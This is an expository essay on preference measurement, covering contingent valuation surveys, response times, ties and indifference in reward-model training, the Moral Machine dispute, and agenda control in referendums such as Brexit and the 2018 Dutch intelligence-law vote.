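Researchers can learn more from each respondent by asking a second question. In the double-bounded format, someone who accepts the first price is then asked about a higher one, and someone who refuses it is asked about a lower one. A person who says yes at $20 and no at $35 must value the policy somewhere between the two, whereas the first answer alone would have set no upper limit. *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen, 1991) showed that in large samples this format gives more precise estimates than a single question.

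The calculation assumes that the same underlying value produces both answers. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* relaxes this assumption and finds that the values behind the first and second answers are highly correlated but not identical. Treating them as identical can severely distort the results.

One reason is that the first price can influence the second answer. Suppose a respondent values cleaner air at $30 and has just agreed to pay $10. With $10 in mind as a reasonable price, she may refuse $25, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that her value lies between $10 and $25. *A general model of starting point bias in double-bounded dichotomous contingent valuation* (Chien, Huang and Shaw, 2005) found strong anchoring of this kind in a survey about the health benefits of better air quality in three Taiwanese cities.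 Without a correction, the survey seriously understated willingness to pay. The paper found no significant tendency for respondents to say yes regardless of the price.

A second price can also make the first look negotiable, which gives respondents a reason to answer strategically. Whitehead and colleagues therefore describe the format as accepting more bias in return for more precision. According to *Controlling starting-point bias in double-bounded contingent valuation surveys*, previous studies had found that correcting for the influence of the first price removed all the extra precision, though the paper proposes a correction that preserves some of it.

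Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello (2001), in *One-and-One-Half Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, propose removing the surprise by telling respondents at the start that the cost will lie between two figures. The interviewer asks about one of the figures, chosen at random, and asks about the other only if the first answer doesn't already settle it. Someone who refuses the lower figure, for instance, isn't asked about the higher one. This method gives much of the gain in precision that comes from always asking a second question.

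Researchers can also ask a series of separate yes-or-no questions that vary both the policy and the price. Whitehead and colleagues report one study in which answers to a series of questions showed that people would pay more for a larger benefit, but answers to single questions did not. The series gives respondents a reason to answer truthfully only if they treat each question as independent of the others.

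### How long people take to answer

A survey or labelling tool can record how long each answer takes without asking extra questions. Suppose two people both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, but one decides in five seconds and the other in ten. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, use this example to argue that the faster person probably has the stronger preference for waiting.

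The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options, which builds up at a rate v, the difference in value between them. She decides when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold, b, which is higher for more cautious people. The probability that she picks the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), and the average time she takes is (b / v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a curve that levels off at one. If the researcher ignores the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows results for a threshold of 1, with time in arbitrary units.

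| Difference in value | Chance of picking the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Between the last two rows, the choices barely change but the time halves. Response times are therefore most useful where choice rates barely change with strength of preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* combines the two measures in a simple estimate. If one option counts as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals v / b.

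Response times can also help when a researcher does not know how people's errors are distributed. *Time Will Tell* (2018) gives a condition on the distribution of response times under which the researcher can still infer from choices which option a person prefers.

Konovalov and Krajbich tested the idea on people making real choices about money. In one experiment, 61 people began with the same offer, a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who took longer to do so were less averse to losses across all 30 choices in the experiment. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted, but that group was too small for a firm conclusion.

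In three other experiments, on gambling, waiting for money and sharing it, Konovalov and Krajbich looked at questions that most people had answered the same way. Response times on these questions correlated with preferences estimated from the full set of choices, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.84 in groups of 19 to 26 people. Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same gamble twice, the choices they later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds, while those they repeated had taken 1.4 seconds.

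This is good evidence that response times contain information about strength of preference in quick, repetitive choices. But most decisions in these experiments took one to three seconds, and Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower, more complex ones. A long pause could mean that someone is nearly indifferent, or that she is thinking carefully about something that matters to her.

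### Response times and preference labels

Researchers have recently proposed using response times to train reward models, but much of their evidence comes from simulations. Sawarni and colleagues prove that adding response times removes the exponential growth in error. They tested their method on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, using an existing scoring model to stand in for people's preferences and a drift-diffusion model to generate the choices and response times. The method clearly reduced the error, but the experiment could not show whether real annotators behave like the drift-diffusion model. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* comes closer to real behaviour by fitting the model to three datasets of recorded choices and times, but it then simulates new answers from the fitted model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*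 (2026) proves that binary labels alone are not always enough for an AI system to learn a new person's preferences from a few examples, but that adding response times makes them sufficient under the drift-diffusion model.

A cautious person with a weak preference can make the same choices as a hasty person with a strong one. From choices alone, a researcher can estimate only the product of the threshold, b, and the strength of preference, v. Response times separate the two, because the very fastest answers depend almost entirely on the threshold. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a researcher can then recover a population's average strength of preference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it does not cover a group in which some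 annotators are more careful than others.

They also tested the method on recorded response times, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. They tried to recover how the average person weighed money against waiting, as estimated from each participant's own choices. On a measure of similarity where 1 is perfect, the estimate from pooled choices alone levelled off at about 0.994, so adding response times improved it only slightly, to about 0.998.

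Judging AI responses is a much slower task, and response times helped little in the one direct test on such data. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, in which 227 crowd workers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgements of each pair. Because some people read faster than others, the researchers compared response times only within each annotator's own work. They then trained the reward model to score two responses further apart when the annotator had chosen between them more quickly. The method performed poorly with these recorded times, although on simulated data it had needed only 61% to 83% as many labels to match a standard reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that other tasks obscured the timings, since annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and write a justification.

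Agreement between annotators worked better. Treating pairs on which the four annotators agreed as stronger preferences improved accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement is a choice rate based on four answers. Most preference datasets lack it because they collect one label per pair, and it is expensive to collect because each pair needs four judgements.

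Response times might be more useful in a simpler labelling task, but they would not solve the problem of the misspelling and the drug dose. An annotator can spot a misspelling in a second but may need several minutes to check a dose. A method that treats fast answers as strong preferences would rate her preference for correct spelling above her preference for a correct dose.

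## Indifference, ties and refusing to choose

An annotator who sees no difference between two responses still has to pick one, and the developer stores her choice as a preference. The same happens when she has no opinion, cannot compare the two, or dislikes both. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested what changes when people can decline to choose, and statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties.

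### Four states behind one answer

Suppose four annotators compare the goldfish poems from Lambert's lecture, and all four tick poem A. The first has read both carefully and finds them equally good. The second doesn't care about poetry and has no opinion. The third has a clear view of each poem but cannot weigh neat rhymes against a good joke. The fourth thinks both are bad. The developer gets four identical labels, although each annotator's state of mind should affect the scores differently.

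| State | Effect of slightly improving poem B | What it implies for the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | She switches to B | They should be equal |
| No opinion | Nothing predictable | Nothing |
| Inability to compare | She probably still cannot choose | Neither should be clearly higher |
| Rejection of both | She may switch to B, but still dislikes it | Both should be low |

If a large group of indifferent annotators choose at random, they split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model correctly estimates a gap of zero between the two options' scores. Random answers from people without an opinion distort the estimate more, because they dilute everyone else's answers. Suppose that 60% of annotators have a view and nine in ten of those prefer A, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. If the other 40% guess, A wins 74% of the time and the estimated gap falls to 1.0. The model cannot represent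 rejection of both options, because it uses only the difference between their scores.

People without an opinion do not necessarily answer at random, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse to AI training. Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their answers months later, which suggested that many had no stable attitude to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two datasets of human judgements about AI. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

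Those annotators therefore affected the results a great deal, but they may still have had opinions. Some may have held unusual views and expressed them carelessly, in which case removing those annotators also removes their views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A 75% of the time may have a genuine but weak preference. They object that a random utility model cannot distinguish this person from someone whose answers vary because she has no preference.

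### Neither better nor equal

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that two options can fail to be equal even though neither is better. A respondent might compare a wetlands project with the survival of her neighbour's farm and judge neither to be better. If she valued the two exactly equally, adding one hectare to the wetlands would make her prefer the project. But if she finds the choice just as hard as before, she did not value them equally.

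The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options may still be comparable. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and imagines a third artist, Talentlessi, who works in Michelangelo's field and has hardly any talent. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi. She then imagines a series of artists running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang holds that one small improvement cannot make an artist who is comparable with Mozart incomparable with him, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

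John Broome, another philosopher, attributes such cases to vagueness in the word "better". Arguments built from many small steps are known to be unreliable when they depend on a vague word. For example, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing all of them does. A third view is that one option is better but the person cannot tell which.

Researchers can use the test behind this dispute without settling it. A respondent who is indifferent about the wetlands project at $23 will say yes at $22. A respondent who finds birds and money hard to compare might hesitate at every price from $10 to $40. A survey that asks each person about one price and accepts only yes or no cannot distinguish these respondents, and the second one's answer will look like either a firm value or an error.

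### The Moral Machine dispute

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid killing someone. Each visitor saw two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing one group or swerving and killing another, and chose one. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports a total of 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people. Edmond Awad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported in 2018 that visitors preferred to save the young over the old and, less strongly, women over men, the fit over the unfit and people of high social status over people of low status.

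Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors had no direct way to say that a car should ignore such traits. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom into two groups. The 1,129 people in the first group chose between two policies, such as killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other 1,223 had a third option, such as treating the lives of men and women equally. When the choice involved men and women, 87.7% of the first group chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second chose equal treatment.

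People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have held similar views. About 86% of the first group must therefore have chosen to save women even though they would have picked equal treatment if it had been offered. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the forced answers gives a gap of 2.0 in favour of saving women, which looks like a strong preference. The forced answers show which sex people would favour if a car had to choose by sex, but hardly anyone wanted cars to choose that way.

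Bigman and Gray anticipated the objection that equal treatment was popular only because its description did not mention killing. In a second study, they gave 843 Americans a third option in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal traits. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, rather than one that also considered personal traits.

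Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2020) replied that the wording still mattered, since the third option in the first study could equally have been phrased as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They calculated that the second study's more neutral wording had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On age, support fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. The change of participants may explain some of the drop, since the second study used an American online panel instead of the two quasi-representative national samples.

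They also defended the original design. Every scenario involved at least two moral considerations, so a visitor who thought cars should ignore age could ignore it herself and decide on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have had no statistical effect on the results. This is a good reply to the claim that the experiment could not detect a wish for equality. It also explains why the experiment found only a weak preference for saving women, although 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's first group chose to save women when nothing else was at stake.

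Awad and colleagues then presented unpublished data from nine sliders, one for each consideration, that visitors could set after making 13 decisions. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the results largely matched the forced choices. People again strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness, inaction and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, where the forced choices had shown only weak preferences. Social status was the exception, because people's decisions had favoured high-status characters but their most common slider setting was equality.

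However, each slider started at an estimate of that visitor's preference based on her own forced choices, so leaving it alone counted as agreement. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern in a stricter test that included only people who had moved the slider in question. Even these people may have stopped too close to the starting point, just as the first price in a double-bounded survey can pull the second answer towards it. The agreement between sliders and forced choices is therefore weak evidence that the forced choices measured what people wanted. The disagreement on social status is stronger evidence of a mismatch, because people had to move the slider to express it.

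Five years later, Bigman helped to show that his third option, "treat equally", was ambiguous. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. If it chooses at random, both have an equal chance of survival. If it always stays on course, the woman dies, but not because she is a woman. Neither rule depends on gender, so "treat equally" could mean either. They call this shared feature impartiality and argue that it only excludes things the car must not consider, so a programmer needs a further rule.

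In the study, 102 people faced three dilemmas, each in three versions that differed in how the third option worked. Participants chose that option 76% of the time when the car stayed on course, 67% when the victim was picked at random and 61% when the car alternated between victims. They chose it 90% of the time for gender and 74% for social status, but only 41% for age, where the rest preferred to save the child. The sample is small, but everyone saw every version, so the differences between versions are fairly credible. The comparison with the earlier results on age is less credible because the questions were worded differently.

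In all these studies, people who chose the third option had a firm opinion about how to program the car, and it ruled out both of the original answers. They were not indifferent between saving men and saving women.

### "Don't know", middle answers and "would not vote"

Survey researchers have compared questions with and without a middle or "don't know" option since at least the 1970s. Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman reported in 1980 that adding a middle answer, such as keeping things as they are, drew people away from both sides, especially those with weak feelings. The balance between the two sides usually stayed the same among everyone else. Their 1981 book reached a similar conclusion about an explicit "don't know" option. Forcing a choice on these questions therefore exaggerated how many people had taken a side, but usually did not change which side was ahead.

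In price surveys, the number of people who take a side also affects the estimate of value. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised researchers to add a "would not vote" option to yes-or-no valuation questions. *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1995) tested the advice by repeating an earlier survey about the spill. Interviewers described a plan to prevent another spill with a fleet of escort ships, and asked respondents whether they would vote for it at a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120. They asked 300 people the standard question and gave another 322 the "would not vote" option as well.

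The share who voted neither for nor against rose from 6.7% to 17.7%. But when Carson and colleagues counted these people as opponents, median willingness to pay was almost the same in both versions, at $46.03 and $45.54. They concluded that most people who chose "would not vote" would otherwise have voted against the plan. The evidence is reasonable but imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval around each median ran from about $30 to almost $70.

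The result also depends on counting non-voters as opponents. On that basis, 53% of the first group and 52% of the second supported the plan across the four taxes. Many researchers at the time dropped people who answered "don't know". Doing the same here would have raised support to 56% in the first group and 63% in the second, so the extra option would have seemed to make the plan more popular.

A doubtful respondent can sensibly vote no when that means keeping her money and leaving things as they are. An unsure annotator comparing two AI responses has no such default, and may pick at random, choose the longer response, or choose the one she read first.

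Another approach keeps the price but records how certain people are. The answers to a polychotomous question might run from "definitely yes" through "probably yes" and "not sure" to "definitely no". The researcher must then decide which answers count as support. If 30% of respondents say "definitely yes" at $20, 25% say "probably yes" and 15% are unsure, support is 30%, 55% or 70%, depending on which answers the researcher counts. With a yes-or-no question, each respondent decides how certain to be before saying yes, and the researcher never learns what level of certainty each one required.

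A voter in a referendum can hand in a blank ballot, which distinguishes her from people who stayed at home. A large number of blank ballots may embarrass a government, but officials cannot tell whether any one voter was indifferent, undecided, unable to compare the options or angry about both. Blank ballots usually don't affect the result either, so a proposal with 40 votes for, 35 against and 25 blank would pass.

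When a referendum requires a minimum turnout, a blank ballot can help the side the voter likes least. Italy requires half of the electorate to take part before a vote can repeal a law, and blank ballots count towards that half. Opponents of repeal often do better by staying at home, which makes them indistinguishable from people who do not care.

### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator always prefers one response, even if the two are equally good. Two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, add a tie as a third outcome. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind each and apply both to language models in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

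Rao and Kupper assumed that people cannot perceive very small differences. If the difference that an annotator perceives is below a threshold, she declares a tie. With d again as A's lead over B, the probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−d)),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(d)),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A) × P(B),

where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold.

Davidson instead wanted ties to leave the odds between the two responses unchanged. A should still beat B exp(d) times as often as B beats A, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. This gives

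P(A) = exp(d/2) / T,

P(B) = exp(−d/2) / T,

P(tie) = 2ν / T,

where T = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν and ν is zero or more.

The choice between these models determines whether it is safe to discard ties. Suppose A is really ahead by 2.2 and people would call two equally good responses a tie half the time, so ν is 3 for Rao and Kupper and 1 for Davidson. The last two columns show the gap a developer would estimate with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In the first of these columns, annotators must choose and toss a coin when they see a tie. In the second, they can declare ties and the developer discards them.

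| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Estimated gap, forced choice | Estimated gap, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 75% | 21% | 4% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Davidson | 56% | 38% | 6% | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Forcing a choice makes the gap look too small under both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove this for the Rao–Kupper model and show that the error persists even with unlimited data. Discarding ties gives the right gap if the Davidson model is correct, but exaggerates it if the Rao–Kupper model is. A developer can tell which model fits better only by letting annotators declare ties and keeping the results.

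### The first experiments with ties in training

Developers of leading open models were already discarding close pairs when researchers began these experiments. According to Chen and colleagues, Llama 3's developers dropped pairs of similar responses, and Qwen2's developers kept only the best and worst of several responses to each prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested the practice on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Standard direct preference optimization has no label for a tie, so it treated the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, and adding tied pairs made the trained models worse. When the researchers labelled these pairs as ties and used either of the two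 extended models, the trained models performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to their starting point.

The model trained only on clear pairs almost always implied a near-certain preference for one translation when given new tied pairs. In one comparison based on the Rao–Kupper model, it correctly recognised 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties, while the version trained with labelled ties recognised 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

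Liu and colleagues had two AI models mark ties in a well-known human preference dataset. One found 847 and the other 3,553 among more than 160,000 pairs, so the number of ties depended heavily on which model was judging. A tie-aware training method gave better results than the standard one when ties made up a large enough share of the data. *TODO*, another 2024 paper, also trained language models on three-way preferences. But Chen's and Liu's teams got their ties from automatic scores or AI models, so neither tested whether the methods work when people report that they are indifferent.

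### Whether discarding near-ties helps

More recent work gives developers a reason to keep at least some ties. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out that many questions have several equally good answers. If a reward model scores "red" well above "green" when someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, training will push the language model towards always answering "red". Their benchmark includes 102 such questions. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. The best model overall scored 81 out of 100 on these questions, and several other highly ranked models scored below 70.

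Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, found that ties can prevent this problem in AI-generated video. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on a particular quality. The researchers trained one reward model on pairs of a pass and a fail, and another on the same kind of pairs plus pairs of passes labelled as ties. The two were almost equally accurate, at 77.6% and 78.3%. But a video generator trained with the second scored higher on independent measures of how realistic people looked (0.900 against 0.869) and of motion quality (0.33 against 0.17). Lian and colleagues explain that, without ties, a reward model can give a few good videos unusually high scores because of some superficial feature, which the generator then learns to imitate.

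They did not treat two failed videos as a tie, because one might be much worse than the other. Recording "both bad" as "equal" would teach the reward model to ignore such differences.

Other results give less reason to keep ties. *RENEW* (2026) studied AI systems that learn to predict simple game environments and found only small, inconsistent differences between discarding ties and counting them as half a win for each side. Developers also still discard ties in new datasets. Annotators for *EditScore* (2025), which evaluates edited images, could place several images in the same tier, but the final data exclude every pair of images from the same tier.

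On this evidence, recording a near-tie as a win does more harm than discarding it. Labelling it as a tie reduces accuracy slightly or not at all, and the video experiment suggests that doing so can improve the system the developer eventually trains. That benefit still needs testing on language models, with ties that people reported themselves.

### What a tie means

Public rankings of AI models need a rule for counting large numbers of ties. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response or declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that the site's ranking counts a tie as one win and one loss. This pulls the two models' scores closer together.

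Tang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) that this misreads the votes. In three datasets from the site, 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Ignoring them when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including later draws, by 0.5% to 3% on average. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but they were only weakly related to how close the two models' ratings were. If two models both name the capital of France correctly, the draw is due more to the question than to the models.

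*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found the opposite pattern on the same site. Its median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models, but 21.1% for closely matched pairs. The two studies may not count the same votes as ties. Chatbot Arena has also let users say that both responses are bad, and counting those votes as ties would raise the tie rate and make it depend more on how hard the question was.

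AI judges can score two responses as tied even when one is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of pairs tied. The researchers then asked GPT-5 to directly compare tied pairs in which one response was known to be better. It chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so most of those ties arose because it had used so few scores. Direct comparison, however, can produce too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-question conversations, even though the tie category also covered cases where both responses were poor.

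Newer labelling schemes still combine states that a developer would want to keep separate. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), "tie" means either that the responses are comparable in quality or that neither is clearly better, so it covers both indifference and inability to choose. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gives annotators four labels: A, B, tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". An annotator who is sure that both answers are bad would use the same label as one who has no idea. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) describes a training method that accepts both ties and missing comparisons, so a developer could leave a pair unranked when annotators cannot compare it. The developer would first need a separate label for each state, and annotators who can tell which state they are in.

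## Options that never reach the ballot or the annotator

An annotator who dislikes both poems about the goldfish cannot ask for a third, just as a voter who dislikes both answers on a ballot paper cannot add another. Whoever picks the two options settles part of the question before anyone answers it, a power political scientists call agenda control.

### Three British referendums

The ballot in the United Kingdom's 2011 referendum left out proportional representation, so voters who wanted it had to decide whether the alternative vote was a step towards it or an obstacle. In New Zealand in 1992, voters said whether they wanted a new system and which of four replacements they preferred (Wagenaar, 2021, *Voting beyond vetoing*). The winner, a form of proportional representation, then faced the existing system in a run-off. Wagenaar suggests in *Referendums can be more effective if voters can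 choose from several options* that a British ballot could also have listed several systems.

Scotland's 2014 independence referendum left out "devolution max", under which Scotland would have stayed in the United Kingdom with far more power over its own affairs. Wagenaar notes that a significant share of voters favoured this option, and that policymakers had seriously considered a ballot with several options. Supporters of devolution max had to choose between independence, which was more change than they wanted, and a No vote, which didn't guarantee any change.

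In the UK's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, 51.9% voted to leave. That one answer covered every option from staying in the EU's single market to leaving with no agreement.

Later polls give some idea of what a ballot with more options might have shown. What UK Thinks' *If you had to choose one outcome would you prefer* collects five YouGov polls from 2019 that offered four outcomes. In the September poll, 33% wanted to remain after a new referendum, 26% to leave without a deal, 18% to leave but stay in the single market and customs union, and 6% to leave on the terms already negotiated. Remaining was the most popular single outcome, but 50% chose one of the three ways of leaving.

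Adding an option could also change how popular the others looked. Full Fact's *Does 61% of the country now back Remain?* describes a YouGov survey in which 45% would have voted to remain and 29% for Theresa May's deal when those were the only choices. When "no deal" was also offered, 28% chose it, support for May's deal fell to 10%, and support for remaining barely changed, at 44%. Most of the deal's apparent supporters evidently preferred another option. Full Fact adds that claims that "no deal" was the public's favourite were based on similarly restricted choices.

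In spring 2018, Grant, Rohr and colleagues asked 916 people to choose between unlabelled packages of terms on trade, travel, migration and other issues. Their paper, *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?* (2018), concluded that the public wanted a deal close to membership of the European Economic Area, which includes access to the single market. In the YouGov polls, only 12% to 18% picked an outcome of that kind. Both findings could be right, because many people may rank a compromise second even if few rank it first. But the studies used different methods in different years, so they do not establish that this compromise would have beaten the alternatives.

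### Picking the pair can pick the winner

Suppose that three voters rank three outcomes as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remain | Deal | No deal |
| 2 | Deal | No deal | Remain |
| 3 | No deal | Remain | Deal |

The third voter wants to leave without a deal. She thinks a deal would bind the country to rules it no longer helps to write, so she would rather remain than accept one.

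Voters 1 and 3 prefer remaining to the deal, voters 1 and 2 prefer the deal to no deal, and voters 2 and 3 prefer no deal to remaining. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

Suppose a parliament with these preferences votes on two of the outcomes and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with remaining against the deal, remaining wins and then loses to no deal. If it starts with the deal against no deal, the deal wins and then loses to remaining. If it starts with no deal against remaining, no deal wins and then loses to the deal. The outcome that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. In a referendum with a single question, whoever picks the pair can also decide the result.

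An LSE article (2019) discusses Brexit as a possible case of cyclic preferences. Cutting the list to two options removes the cycle, but the article calls this arguably the most arbitrary response, since someone has to choose which two. Tyson's *Parliamentary Brexit endgame* makes a similar point about the House of Commons. If MPs' preferences formed a cycle, whoever controlled procedure would have substantial power over the result, and the legal default if MPs agreed on nothing would have an advantage.

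Wagenaar observes that there is little evidence of such cycles in practice. Without a cycle or an exact tie, one option beats each of the others in a two-way vote. If people vote sincerely, that option wins whatever the order of the votes, as long as it is on the agenda. Leaving an option off the agenda is therefore a more reliable way to control the result than choosing the order.

Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian propose putting every Brexit option with some minimum level of support on the ballot and dropping the least popular in successive rounds until two remain. They designed the procedure for people who vote strategically. If people instead vote for their favourite, a compromise that few rank first can be eliminated early.

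### When one answer depends on another

A voter might most want to leave the EU but stay in the single market, and would rather remain than lose the single market. She cannot answer "leave or remain?" until she knows whether leaving means losing the single market. Her preferences are non-separable, meaning her answer to one question depends on the answer to another.

Asking both questions on the same day does not solve the problem. Suppose a town votes separately on whether to build a pool and whether to build a library. One voter wants only the pool, another wants only the library, and a third wants both. The first two would rather have neither than pay for both. If each votes for the combination she likes best, the pool and the library each pass by two to one. The town then builds both, the result two of the three voters like least.

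With three projects, the winning combination may be one that nobody voted for. If each of three voters wants a different pair of projects, every project passes by two to one and the town builds all three. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker named this the paradox of multiple elections in 1998. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou, who analysed non-separable preferences in referendums, worried that the result could also be the one voters like least. That would happen here if each voter thought that building all three projects would ruin the town.

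Listing every combination of answers on the ballot would avoid this problem, but three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations and ten have 1,024. The problem arose with only two questions in Puerto Rico's 2012 referendum. On the first question, 54% voted to change the island's relationship with the United States. On the second, 61% chose statehood from three alternatives. We can't tell from either figure whether a majority preferred statehood to the existing arrangement. New Zealand later avoided this problem by holding a run-off.

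### Ballots with three or more options

Wagenaar found 106 multi-option referendums held between 1848 and 2019 at the highest level of government in countries and dependent territories. She counted only votes with at least three mutually exclusive options and one outcome. About two-thirds had exactly three options, and the most common subjects included constitutional status and electoral reform.

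In 62% of these referendums, voters marked one option and the option with the most votes won, although about half of those referendums also required an absolute majority. This method penalises similar options. In the Cook Islands in 1994, most voters wanted to shorten the five-year parliamentary term, but they split between three years and four, so the five-year term won with 41.8%. In the Virgin Islands in 1978, 41.5% wanted the death penalty for all first-degree murders and 13.8% wanted it under certain conditions, but the option to oppose it altogether won with 44.7%.

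A government can split the vote for a reform it dislikes by adding a milder version to the ballot. Swiss campaigners often withdrew their own proposals once a counter-proposal appeared, because they feared this would happen. Since 1987, Swiss voters have been able to approve both proposals and answer a third question about which they prefer if both pass. In one of six referendums that used the third question, the proposal with more approvals lost to the other on that question.

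Another 11% of the referendums provided for a run-off. In Newfoundland in 1948, self-government led union with Canada by 44.6% to 41.1% in the first round, but union won the second with 52.3%. Four referendums let voters rank the options. In each, no option had a majority of first choices, but one gained a majority after votes for the weakest options moved to those voters' next choices.

These methods cannot measure support for an option that is missing from the list. Puerto Rico's 1998 ballot left out the existing commonwealth arrangement, and "none of the above" won with 50.3% of the vote.

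### What Dutch voters could not say in 2018

In March 2018, the Netherlands held an advisory referendum on a law that gave the intelligence services wider powers to collect data. The result was 49.4% against, 46.5% in favour and 4.0% blank. Many critics wanted to amend the law instead of abolishing it.

In a study first published as *Beyond for or against?* (2019), Wagenaar surveyed 1,671 adults from a representative panel during the five days before the vote. She offered them four options: the old law, the new law, the new law with stricter rules on storing and sharing data, and the new law with both those rules and stricter independent oversight. Respondents ranked all four and marked each one they approved of. She weighted the answers to correct for having too many people who planned to vote and too many who supported the law.

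| Measure | New law | Stricter data rules | Stricter data rules and oversight | Old law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 27% | 11% | 35% | 26% |
| Approval | 45% | 56% | 69% | 34% |
| Borda count (share of maximum points) | 53% | 56% | 64% | 33% |

The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a fourth. The version with stricter data rules and oversight, which was not on the real ballot, came first on every measure. In two-way comparisons based on the rankings, it would have beaten the new law with 58%, the version with stricter data rules alone with 60%, and the old law with 72%.

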